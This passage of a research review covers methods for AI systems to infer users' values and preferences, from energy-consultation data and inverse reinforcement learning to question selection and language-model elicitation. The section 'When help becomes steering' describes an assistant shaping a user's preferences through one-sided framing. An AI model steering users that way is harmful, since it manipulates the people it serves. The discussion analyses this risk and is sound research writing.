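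Four annotators read the explanations and agreed on a list of 18 values. The researchers kept five that came up at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone taking charge of the energy transition), cooperation and self-determination. They dropped a sixth, necessity, because they thought it was poorly formulated. They then linked a value to a policy option if at least 20 explanations for that option mentioned that value.

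| Policy option | Average points | Values linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | All five |
| Inhabitants do it themselves | 21.72 | All five |
| The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness, leadership, cooperation |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape |
| Energy storage | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, self-determination |
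| Becoming a major energy supplier | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, cooperation |

These links are a first guess that applies to everyone, and the methods differ mainly in how they adjust it to a particular person. The example here is an invented resident, Sanne, who gives 60 points to the municipality taking the lead and writes that somebody has to be in charge, which an annotator labels as leadership. She gives 30 points to inhabitants doing it themselves and writes that people should decide about their own homes, which the annotator labels as self-determination. She gives the last 10 points to becoming a major supplier and doesn't say why.

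*Choices only* scores each value by adding up the points Sanne gave to the options linked to it. Cost-effectiveness is linked to all three of her options, so it gets 100 points. Leadership is linked to the first two, so it gets 90.

*Reasons only* ignores the points and counts how many of her explanations mention each value.

*Tie-breaking* starts from the choices-only ranking. When two values are tied and the user has mentioned only one of them, that one moves ahead. Sanne's ranking doesn't change, because she mentioned either both or neither of the values in each tie.

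*Reasons over choices* looks for values that Sanne never mentioned but that rank above one she did. Cost-effectiveness ranks above leadership, but she defended the municipality's role by talking about leadership. The method therefore treats cost-effectiveness as irrelevant to that choice, removes the link and recalculates. After the same step for her second option, cost-effectiveness keeps only the 10 points from the option she did not explain.

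*Comparing reasons* checks for conflicts between Sanne's explanations. She mentioned leadership for one option and self-determination for the other, even though both values are linked to both options. The method removes the link between each value and the option for which she didn't mention it. Leadership falls to 60 points and self-determination to 30.

The researchers also ran a *combined* method, which compares reasons first, then puts reasons over choices, and finally breaks ties.

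| Method | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only (points) | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Reasons only (mentions) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reasons over choices (points) | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Comparing reasons (points) | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 30 |
| Combined (points) | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

On its own, comparing reasons makes Sanne's result worse, because it takes points away from the two values she wrote about and leaves the others unchanged. The next step in the combined method corrects this. The points then show that leadership matters more to her than self-determination, which her reasons don't make clear.

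Giving priority to reasons rests on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that to value something is, in part, to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a value influenced Sanne's decision, it should therefore appear in her explanation. It is a strong assumption that the values she didn't mention had no influence. She may have left out cost because it seemed too obvious, or because she was typing on her phone. People can also choose by intuition and find respectable reasons afterwards. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge the psychological research on intuitive moral judgement but say they are not modelling how people make moral decisions. They treat valuing as deliberation because they want to support public participation, where people are supposed to give reasons.

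### How well the methods did

Two evaluators who knew the consultation, but not the methods, read participants' points and explanations. For each participant, they compared up to four pairs of values and judged which value mattered more, or whether the two were equal. They made 1,047 judgements, of which 766 were definite. Both evaluators made a definite judgement on 269 comparisons, and they agreed on only 122 of these (45%).

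The researchers concentrated on those 122. The combined method agreed with the evaluators in 71.3% of them, according to the appendix to *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation*. This is 2.64 times the rate for choices only, which must have been about 27%. Reasons only and reasons over choices also did much better than choices only, while comparing reasons did slightly worse.

Siebert and colleagues originally reported a ratio of 3.31 for the same 122 comparisons. Between the two papers, the team removed a link between cooperation and large-scale generation, which only 17 explanations supported. They also began passing the corrected links, as well as the ranking, from one step of the combined method to the next. Either change could have affected the ratio.

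The improvement over the choices-only method looks larger than it is because that method was a weak baseline. Someone guessing at random among "more", "less" and "equal" would have matched the evaluators about 33% of the time. The choices-only method did worse than that, partly because the researchers had picked pairs on which the methods disagreed. It is also flawed by design because it ranks cost-effectiveness first or joint first for everyone. Cost-effectiveness is linked to all six options, so it receives every point a participant hands out.

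A fairer comparison is with the method that used only reasons, which the combined method barely outperformed. The study therefore gives good evidence that written reasons help, but little evidence that choices add much once the reasons are available. Even the first conclusion depends on the evaluators' judgment of which rankings were right. They read the same explanations that the methods used, and nobody asked the participants who supplied the choices and reasons whether the resulting rankings were correct.

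The methods also assume that people mention a value only in favour of an option. If a participant gave few points to large-scale generation because wind turbines would spoil the landscape, her reason is important evidence of her priorities, but the methods cannot represent it.

### Deciding whom to consult

In the 2022 study, people labelled the values in every explanation. An assistant would need software for this, so in the extension Liscio and colleagues trained a Dutch language model to do it. The model scored 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found. Because the model makes mistakes, a conflict between someone's choices and reasons could mean either that it misread the explanation or that the person really chose one way and argued another. Asking the person would help in both cases, but few people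 want to answer follow-up questions about a survey.

The researchers proposed consulting the participants whose choices-only and reasons-only rankings differed most. They simulated the consultations by revealing the annotators' labels for the selected participants, 39 at a time, and retraining the model on those labels. They compared this method with selecting participants at random and with selecting the explanations the model was least certain about.

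All three strategies improved the estimates at about the same rate and came close to the best achievable result with about 30% of the explanations. The proposed strategy tended to select people who had written very little. Their reasons-only rankings were mostly ties, which differ greatly from any definite ranking, so the strategy treated missing information as a conflict. Large differences were also common in this dataset, so they did little to distinguish one person from another.

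### Choices that depend on other people

Participants in the energy consultation could allocate their points without worrying about how anyone would respond. But many of the choices an assistant observes, such as how to word an email, what to offer or when to propose a meeting, depend partly on what the user thinks the other person wants. A supervisor's very polite message to a difficult colleague may reflect her opinion of the colleague more than how much she values politeness.

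Ficici and Pfeffer's negotiation study dealt with the problem that the same choice can reflect different values or different beliefs. Suppose a player can propose to keep eight of ten chips or to split them evenly, and gets nothing if the other player refuses. She proposes the even split. She may care about fairness, or she may care only about her own chips and believe that the other player has just a 50% chance of accepting the lopsided offer. That offer would then bring her four chips on average, while an even split that she is sure the other player will accept would bring her five. A researcher using a model that ignores her beliefs would infer that she cares about fairness in both cases.

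Ficici and Pfeffer gave their model separate parameters for what a player wants and for what she thinks the others want. They proved that two different settings of these parameters cannot produce the same behaviour in every possible situation, so sufficiently varied data can tell them apart. In the example, it helps to observe a game in which the other player badly needs chips and would clearly accept two. The selfish player now asks for eight, and the fair one still offers five. When they applied the model to games between real people, they found that the players' beliefs about each other were slightly wrong. An assistant that assumed its user judged other people correctly would then attribute some of her mistakes about them to her preferences.

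### Learning what a value means and how much it matters

In all the calculations so far, people decided how well each option serves each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want to learn this from data too. They call it the *grounding* of a value, a function that scores how far each option promotes that value in a particular domain. A system first has to learn each value's grounding, and then the weights each person gives to the values.

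Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability, and gives efficiency twice the weight. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals are 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway. If the motorway had scored −1.6 for sustainability, it would still have been greener, but its total would have been −5.8 and the driver would have gone through the city. The system therefore has to learn how much greener one route is than the other, as well as which one is greener.

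For this reason, the researchers train the groundings on graded comparisons. For each value, the system receives two trajectories and a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one of them serves that value. The researchers suggest that people could supply these numbers by rating each trajectory on a scale.

The system estimates the weights using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with arbitrary weights, predicts how someone with those weights would behave, and compares this with what the person does. If the simulated driver uses fast roads more often than the real one, the system lowers the weight on efficiency and repeats the comparison.

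They tested the method on simulated agents in two artificial environments. In one, firefighters in a burning building balance professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). The method recovered the agents' weights almost exactly, estimating 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. It also correctly predicted more than 99% of the agents' preferences between pairs of trajectories.

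In the other environment, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai, and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One simulated driver gave these values weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the method estimated them as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The estimated weights reproduced the driver's routes perfectly, even though the driver gave sustainability no weight. Faster roads in this network also tend to need less fuel, so the same road is usually best for both efficiency and sustainability, and the method can shift weight between them without making its route predictions worse. The error showed up only in comparisons that included inferior routes, where the estimated weights predicted 95% of the driver's preferences.

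These tests were easier than real life in several ways. The simulated agents weighed their values exactly as the method assumes, by adding up weighted scores, and they all shared one understanding of each value. The researchers also gave the algorithm the agents' actual policies to estimate the weights from, but an assistant would have only a sample of its user's behaviour.

### A test on real travellers

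*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) used real choices from a Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose between two train journeys nine times. The journeys differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and *headway*, the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the travellers: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

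The researchers did not ask the travellers what these values meant to them. They counted one journey as more comfortable than another if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28% of choices where one journey was better on only one of these, they let the system determine which was more comfortable.

The system sorts people into groups with similar priorities. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their choices, re-estimates the weights and groundings, and repeats. With everyone in one group, it reproduced 80.7% of the average traveller's choices and put almost all the weight on comfort. With three groups, it reproduced 84.5%:

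| Group | Average size | Main weights |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 |
| Time | 88 | Time efficiency 0.70, comfort 0.26 |
| Cost | 38 | Cost efficiency 0.89 |

The best evidence that these groups are real comes from information that the system did not use. As one would expect, people on business trips made up 23% of the time group but only 9% of all travellers, and people on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost group but only 8% of all travellers. These patterns may also reflect the trip more than the traveller, since someone who chooses a faster trip when their employer pays may well choose a cheaper one when they pay for it themselves.

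The weight on comfort is harder to interpret. The researchers suspect that the system exploited the 28% of cases in which nothing constrained its definition of comfort. If it did, "comfort" partly came to mean whatever predicted people's choices. Consistent with this explanation, the system reproduced only 75.0% of those choices when it had to learn the groundings before estimating a single set of weights, and so could no longer adjust the meaning of comfort to fit them.

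The researchers also trained a model without named values. It reproduced about 96% of the choices, even though it treated all the travellers as one person. Requiring the system to explain choices through weighted values that people can understand therefore made it noticeably less accurate. The researchers conclude that the travellers' preferences are too complex to express as weighted sums of three simple values, and they accept the lower accuracy in return for a model that people can inspect. The more accurate model might be better for an assistant that only has to suggest a train, but named values are useful if the assistant has to explain to its user why it booked a slower train, or let her correct it.

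### From estimated priorities to behaviour

In the train study, the system only had to predict choices. The system in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) also learned a policy for each group, so that it could act on the priorities it had estimated. The agents were again simulated, with 15 firefighters and 28 drivers. The drivers balanced achievement (reaching their destination), safety and comfort.

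The researchers compared two ways of collecting data. In the first, the system learned the groundings, groups and weights from a fixed set of comparisons, then trained its policies. In the second, it kept asking the agents new questions during policy training, about trajectories that its current policies had produced.

In the firefighter environment, the system with the fixed data correctly predicted 91.5% of the agents' preferences in comparisons it had not seen. But the policies it then learned scored 0 on a measure of how well a set of policies serves both values across different trade-offs, while policies trained on the true scores reached 40.5. The system that kept asking questions predicted 96.8% of preferences, and its policies scored about 39.

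The researchers attribute the failure to learned rewards that did not carry over to situations outside the original comparisons. A policy trained to maximize the estimated reward can end up in situations where the estimate is wrong and nobody has been asked about it. Asking the agents about what the system is currently inclined to do shows them those situations, and their answers correct the estimate there.

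## Choosing what to ask and when to stop

In the firefighter simulation, the system did much better when it chose each new question based on what it had already learned. A personal assistant has even more reason to choose well, because its user will put up with only so many questions. In *active elicitation*, the system asks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about the person's priorities. It stops when another answer would not improve its decisions enough to justify the effort.

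*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes an early method for robots to choose their questions, tested on simulated driving. Most people can't demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or score one, but they can watch two and say which they prefer. The system generated pairs of manoeuvres that the car could physically perform and showed people the pair whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. It found the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate them.

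### How much a question can reveal

Researchers measure uncertainty about an answer in *bits*. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an outcome that is certain in advance has none. If someone will pick the first of two options with probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose the question with the highest expected *information gain*:

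information gain = H(the robot's overall prediction) − the average of H(the prediction under each hypothesis).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The second is the user's own uncertainty about her answer, averaged over the priorities she might have. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the user finds easy to give.

With the rationality parameter β at 2, the delivery robot's user picks the fast option A over the quiet option B with probability 0.77 if she is speed-first and 0.23 if she is quiet-first. Both types are equally likely at the start, so the robot predicts A with probability 0.5 and has 1 bit of uncertainty about her answer. If it knew her type, it would still have 0.78 bits, so asking her to choose between A and B should yield 0.22 bits of information about her type. Asking her to choose between a delivery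 that is both fast and quiet and one that is neither yields 0 bits, because both types pick the first with probability 0.88.

| Question | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | User's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| A or B with twice the contrast | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| A or an exact copy of A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
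| Both fast and quiet, or neither | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.21 |

The last column shows *volume removal*, the measure Sadigh and colleagues used. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the answer, then calculates how much weight is lost on average. By this measure, asking the user to choose between two identical deliveries is as good as asking about A and B. Bıyık and colleagues proved that identical options always get the highest possible score. They concluded that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually doesn't find it.

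Volume removal can also favour questions that are nearly impossible to answer. For example, a household robot might be learning how fast its user would like it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. It would ask her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 because her answer would halve the range, but she could not tell the two speeds apart.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people watching a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by each method and mixed in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that volume removal improves a lot when people may answer "About Equal", but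 that information gain still learns faster.

The best question depends on the system's current estimate of the user's preferences. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), the robot therefore learns from any available demonstrations before it starts choosing comparisons.

### When another question is not worth asking

Answering a question takes some of the user's time and attention. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for this from each question's information gain, and the robot stops when the result is negative for every remaining question. Suppose the delivery robot's user picks A. Asking the same question again would now yield 0.16 bits, and if she picks A again, asking a third time would yield only 0.07. If the penalty is 0.1 bits per question, the robot should stop after two answers. But if she picks A and then B, the robot's estimate of her preferences returns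 to what it was before the first answer, so it should keep asking.

Bits measure how much the robot learns, not how much better it will act. Suppose it has to choose between A and B for one delivery. The user's expected reward is 0.5 if the robot chooses without asking, and 0.66 if it asks once and does what she says. A second answer adds nothing on average, because it either confirms the first or leaves the robot with no reason to favour either option. With three answers, the robot can follow the majority, which raises the expected reward to 0.72. A robot that considers only the next question would stop after the first answer, even if a gain of 0.06 were well worth asking two more.

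*APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes a rule for systems that only need to find the best behaviour. Wilde, Kulić and Smith devised the rule, which selects questions by *regret*, meaning how much worse an action is than the best available one, judged by the person's true priorities. The robot asks about cases where mistaking one set of priorities for another would lead to the most regret. By this reasoning, the thesis supervisor's assistant should ask about a family emergency before it asks how she likes to sign off her emails, even if it is less sure about the emails.

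### Comparing, ranking and clustering

*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) compares asking people to choose between two options with two other ways of asking for their preferences. In *pairwise comparison*, the user compares their current favourite with one new option at a time. In *ranking*, the user inserts each new option into an ordered list of everything seen so far. In *clustering*, the user picks the best option and sorts the others into groups, such as good and bad.

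The system models the user's preferences with a *Gaussian process*, which gives every option an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty. When the user judges one option, the estimates for similar options change too, and their margins shrink. Unlike a weighted sum, the model can represent someone who cares a lot about working from home one day a week but hardly at all about a fourth day. The system chooses the next option by *expected improvement*, which favours options that could turn out much better than the best one so far, because their estimated utility is either high or very uncertain.

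The researchers first simulated users with five objectives, so they knew the true utility of every option. Over 100 runs, ranking and clustering found better options than pairwise comparison did, and found them sooner. Ranking generally did best, though its lead over clustering was not significant when the simulated users made many mistakes. Starting from the assumption that all objectives mattered equally also improved results, but it made them worse later on, so the researchers dropped it after five questions.

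They then recruited 50 people online to choose between job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days working from home. Participants had one minute for each type of question. On average they answered about 15 pairwise questions, or 8 to 10 of the other types. All three types led to jobs of similar utility, so ranking did not keep the advantage it had in the simulations. Most participants still preferred ranking, although they found it slightly more effort and more often felt understood with pairwise comparison. They were answering for a fictional person whose preferences the researchers had described. This let the researchers score the results, but it did not test how well people report their own preferences.

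Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used the system in practice. The researchers simulated two hours of rush hour in one of the city's busiest areas under 256 settings of the traffic controls, and measured 11 objectives concerning delays and queues. They discarded every setting that another one matched or beat on all 11, which left 75. Each expert searched these with both methods and stopped when satisfied.

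| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method used first | Pairwise comparison | Ranking |
| Pairwise comparison | 22 questions, 4 min 6 s | 20 questions, 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking | 8 questions, 1 min 43 s | 12 questions, 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking to pairwise comparison. Ranking led them to the same setting, while pairwise comparison led them to different ones. Each expert spent longer on whichever method came first, so the times don't show which is quicker. The study included only two people and had no record of their true utilities. It shows that they found the tool useful, but not that it identified the best setting for either of them.

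### When the person is also teaching

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from her may act differently to help it learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. In each round, both see the current state, act, and observe each other's action. The robot uses the human's actions to update its belief about θ. Because the reward is always the human's, a robot that sees her make coffee every morning learns to help her get coffee, rather than to get coffee for itself.

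In the main example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot would learn only that θ is below 0.5 and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gets 1.00, and a robot that expects her to teach can infer that she is nearly indifferent. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains 4.1 from the robot's choice after giving up 0.02 on her own.

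Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would miss this signal because it assumes that people behave as though nobody were learning from them. But assuming that people teach is also risky because, as Milli and Dragan (2019) point out in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, a robot may not know whether someone is teaching or just doing the task. They proved that, in any game with a shared reward, taking people's actions literally is more robust to a wrong guess about which they are doing. Their experiments with human data supported the result.

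Good teaching also depends on knowing what the learner currently believes. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) gives the human a reason to act informatively, but assumes she can infer the robot's belief directly. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption. Its simulated human estimates the robot's belief from the robot's actions. She keeps 100 guesses about that belief, gives more weight to those that predicted the robot's latest action, and replaces the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones. She can then choose actions that correct what the robot seems to have misunderstood.

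The researchers tested their method in a cooking task, where the robot has to work out which dish the human is making, and in a grid where certain squares earn or lose points. It outperformed three other methods. One of these, from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), also allowed for human mistakes but left out the human's estimate of the robot's belief.

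They also varied β, which sets how reliably the simulated human chose good actions. With β at 0.5, she acted too randomly for the robot to learn. With β at 10, her picture of the robot's belief became accurate after about 80 steps, compared with 260 when β was 1. But the robot was less confident of her true priorities with β at 10 than at 5, which the researchers attribute to her taking fewer actions that taught it anything. So she could have an accurate picture of the robot's belief while the robot was still partly wrong about her. All the humans in these tests were simulated, and real people are unlikely to keep track of 100 weighted guesses.

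### Robots that explain their proposals

A robot can also tell people what it currently believes. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 135 people in a game where three robot scouts look for a safe path across a map of 400 tiles. On the way they can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore or collect gold. The researchers gave each participant a set of percentages for how much these four goals mattered. The scouts had to infer the percentages from the participant's reactions to their plans.

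In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the participant accepted or rejected it. The scouts assumed that accepted routes fitted her priorities better than rejected ones. They also assumed that she was trying to teach them, so they considered why she had given this combination of answers and not another. They then updated their estimates and moved on. They could not keep revising a rejected plan until she approved it, because that would have amounted to her steering them remotely.

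One group of 45 saw only the proposed routes. Another 45 also got a sentence about the benefits of each proposal, and the remaining 45 got a full account of its benefits and costs and of how the scouts' estimates were changing. The researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ reached 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. If no goals tie, the scouts ordered roughly 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals correctly.

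The scouts learned in the same way in all three groups, so the improvement must have come from better feedback. When a scout explains that it is heading for some gold, the participant knows what she is turning down. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant here, but participants who got full explanations understood the scouts' current estimates better. Explanations did not affect how much participants trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because the scouts always reached their destination in the end.

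As in the job-offer study, researchers gave participants the priorities to convey, so the results show how well people can teach priorities they already know as exact percentages.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

A language model can ask about anything a user can discuss, so developers don't have to prepare a set of options. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach as *generative active task elicitation*. For example, someone who says she likes articles about tennis might follow the professional tour or want to improve her serve, and a model can ask her which.

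The researchers had GPT-4 ask open-ended questions, ask yes-or-no questions, or invent examples for the user to judge. They compared these methods with users writing their own instructions and, for news articles, with users labelling existing examples. The 388 participants each spent five minutes on one method in one domain: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted the participants' answers to new cases.

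The three kinds of questioning beat user-written instructions in 6 of 10 comparisons of final accuracy, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers also took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions did better in every domain, although the study was too small to establish this for moral judgements. Participants generally found answering questions no harder than writing instructions, and often easier. In the email domain, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's instructions than with no information about those people. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

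The researchers told GPT-4 to ask informative questions, but it did not calculate information gain. The conversation ended when time ran out. The researchers suggest adding explicit measures of uncertainty.

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that learns what a user means by a value and encourages them to reflect on it. It first shows the user a varied sample of an agent's behaviour and asks whether each example fits the value, and why. GPT-4 Turbo then lists features the user may be relying on and suggests others to consider. The user can accept or reject these and, if they have changed their mind, explain the examples again. Next, the system predicts the user's verdict on further examples and asks about the one for which its probabilities of "yes" and "no" are closest. It is designed to repeat this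 until it is confident enough about all of them, but in the studies the researchers allowed only one round.

The first study was about respect. Its 21 participants watched an agent pick apples and collect rubbish in a small grid of orchards, some of which belonged to other agents. Between them, the participants used 12 features to judge respect, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or picked up rubbish before apples, and only one pair used the same set. In the second study, nine participants decided whether a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident should stay on course or swerve.

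| Method | Respect (balanced accuracy) | Self-driving car (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations given before reflection only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Random guessing would score 50% in both studies. In the first, people disagreed so much about respect that pooling their labels was useless, and the dialogue did best with only a handful of examples. In the second, people agreed more, and the networks did much better than the dialogue. Labelling 50 scenarios also took participants an average of 12 minutes, compared with 18 for the dialogue, so labels were the better choice in that study.

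Blair and colleagues credit structured reflection for the improvement over the simpler dialogue. But the full system also had more of each participant's answers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reflection from that of extra information.

### People with no settled preference

A more basic objection is that people often have no preference until someone asks. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the reward parameter θ is fixed and the human knows it from the start. Bıyık and colleagues asked their participants to rank the robot's possible priorities before the questions began, to encourage consistent answers. Without such help, someone who hasn't made up her mind might choose A and then B. A system that assumes her priorities are fixed will treat this as a mistake and ask again, even though she may first need to learn more about the options.

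Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, apply this objection to shopping assistants. Someone buying her first hiking boots can state her size and budget, but she can't answer a question about lug depth (how far the tread sticks out) if she has never heard of it. The researchers borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature:

| Kind of feature | Example | What the person needs before forming a preference |
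|---|---|---|
| Search | Price, size | Only a question |
| Experience | The look of a garment | Examples to react to |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation |

In a study with 25 people, participants imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten features. For each feature, they could state a preference, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so these figures do not show whether the preferences would last.

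The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark in which language models advise simulated shoppers on clothes, films and books. Each shopper's target is the last item a real customer bought or rated highly, but the shopper at first knows only a few of the features that matter. The model can talk to the shopper for up to five turns and then recommends five items. It succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

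None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three domains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences, but succeeded only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper form them. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions were enough to bring out every preference, and 27.7% when shoppers also needed examples and explanations. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but did not explain technical features. GPT-5.2 used about a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm something they had already said.

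These models now have successors, so their scores are mainly useful for showing what made the task difficult. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of the example items with complete ones raised its success rate from 36% to 46%.

The shopping simulation is less realistic than the sweater study. The researchers sorted features into the three kinds using statistics from each customer's purchase history, and the results are sometimes odd. For example, the author's name counted as a feature that needs a technical explanation for all 100 simulated readers, although most people can say whether they like an author. The simulated shoppers also form a preference after a single helpful message and never change it.

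### When help becomes steering

An assistant that helps people form preferences can also influence which ones they form. If it explains that deeper lugs grip better in mud, the hiker learns something she can check and use. If it mentions only the advantages of deep lugs, or shows her three ugly pairs of boots with shallow lugs, she may end up wanting deep lugs because of how it presented the choice. She might say she wants deep lugs in both cases, and the assistant would record the same preference.

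CoShop cannot detect this kind of steering. Each shopper's target is fixed in advance, so a shopper who learns about a feature always forms the preference that matches the target. Real people could form different preferences depending on how the feature is explained.

In the study of respect, several participants told interviewers that the system's suggestions had changed their definitions. Some began with a simple rule about staying in one's own orchard and ended with a more detailed view. Blair and colleagues regard this as evidence that reflection helps people clarify their values, and it may well have done so here. But participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue. If the system had talked someone into caring about rubbish, its predictions for that person would also have improved, and the simpler method would have looked worse because it used only what the person had said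 before the suggestions. Higher accuracy therefore can't show whether the system discovered a preference or created one.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 changed people's answers. For each test question, they compared the share of people who answered "yes" after talking to GPT-4 with the share among people who had written their own instructions, and found no shift. This is reassuring about short, fairly neutral conversations. But this comparison would miss a case where the conversation pushed some people towards "yes" and as many others towards "no".

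A stronger test would randomly vary which suggestions people see and in what order. People who have learned different facts may reasonably reach different conclusions, so the researchers would then show each group what the other had seen. If the groups still disagreed, the order or wording had probably shaped their preferences. This test is especially important for systems whose operators profit from changing users, because those operators have a reason to leave out anything that might reverse the change.

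The thesis supervisor's assistant could make the same mistake with a single question. She would say yes if it asked whether students who met the deadline deserve fair treatment, and also if it asked whether a student in a crisis deserves some relief. If it asked only one of these questions, it could become very confident about a priority that its own wording had suggested. It would do better to describe a particular request and mention both considerations. If her answer depended on which it mentioned first, it should leave the decision to her.

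## Inferring values from everyday use

Inferring a user's values from everyday use takes none of her time and avoids the risk that a question's wording will sway her answer. But the assistant then has only the records of that use, such as bookings, searches, conversations and ratings. She produced these records to get something done, and only some contain evidence of her values.

Systems that learn this way extract evidence from conversations and actions, form a hypothesis about the user, update it as more evidence comes in, and apply it to new requests. Suppose someone has looked for a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car. If she asks her assistant to book a flight, the assistant has no earlier flight bookings to copy, so it has to infer that she likes to keep costs down and that this probably means economy class.

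### PREFINE: from past bookings to a new one

Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026) use this example in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*. A *tool call* is a command that a language model sends to another program, such as a booking service, and it often needs details the user didn't mention. The paper's method, PREFINE, fills in those details using a short plain-text description of the user's preferences, which it revises after every session.

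A language model revises the description in three roles. The *generator* reads the current description and the new session, including its tool calls, and proposes a new description. The *verifier* compares this proposal with everything the user has done so far. It checks whether the proposal is supported by the evidence, is general enough to reuse, could guide an action, and has held over time. If the proposal fails, the *refiner* rewrites it using the verifier's objections, up to five times. An accepted description replaces the old one. The table follows one user through four sessions.

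| What the user did | Proposals rejected | Description accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for films with a rating of 6 | 2 | Accepts modest options rather than top-tier ones |
| Checked the weather in San Francisco | 1 | Puts films first but uses other services too |
| Rented a compact car and looked for a cheap restaurant | 0 | Prefers economical, simple options in all areas |
| Looked for a one-star hotel | 0 | Prefers budget-friendly, simple options |

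When the user then asks for a flight, the model reads the last description and books economy.

The first two descriptions are weak because one film search is hardly evidence that someone accepts modest options in general, and the second would fit almost anyone. They did no harm here because later sessions overwrote them, but an assistant that booked a hotel after the first session would have been acting on a guess.

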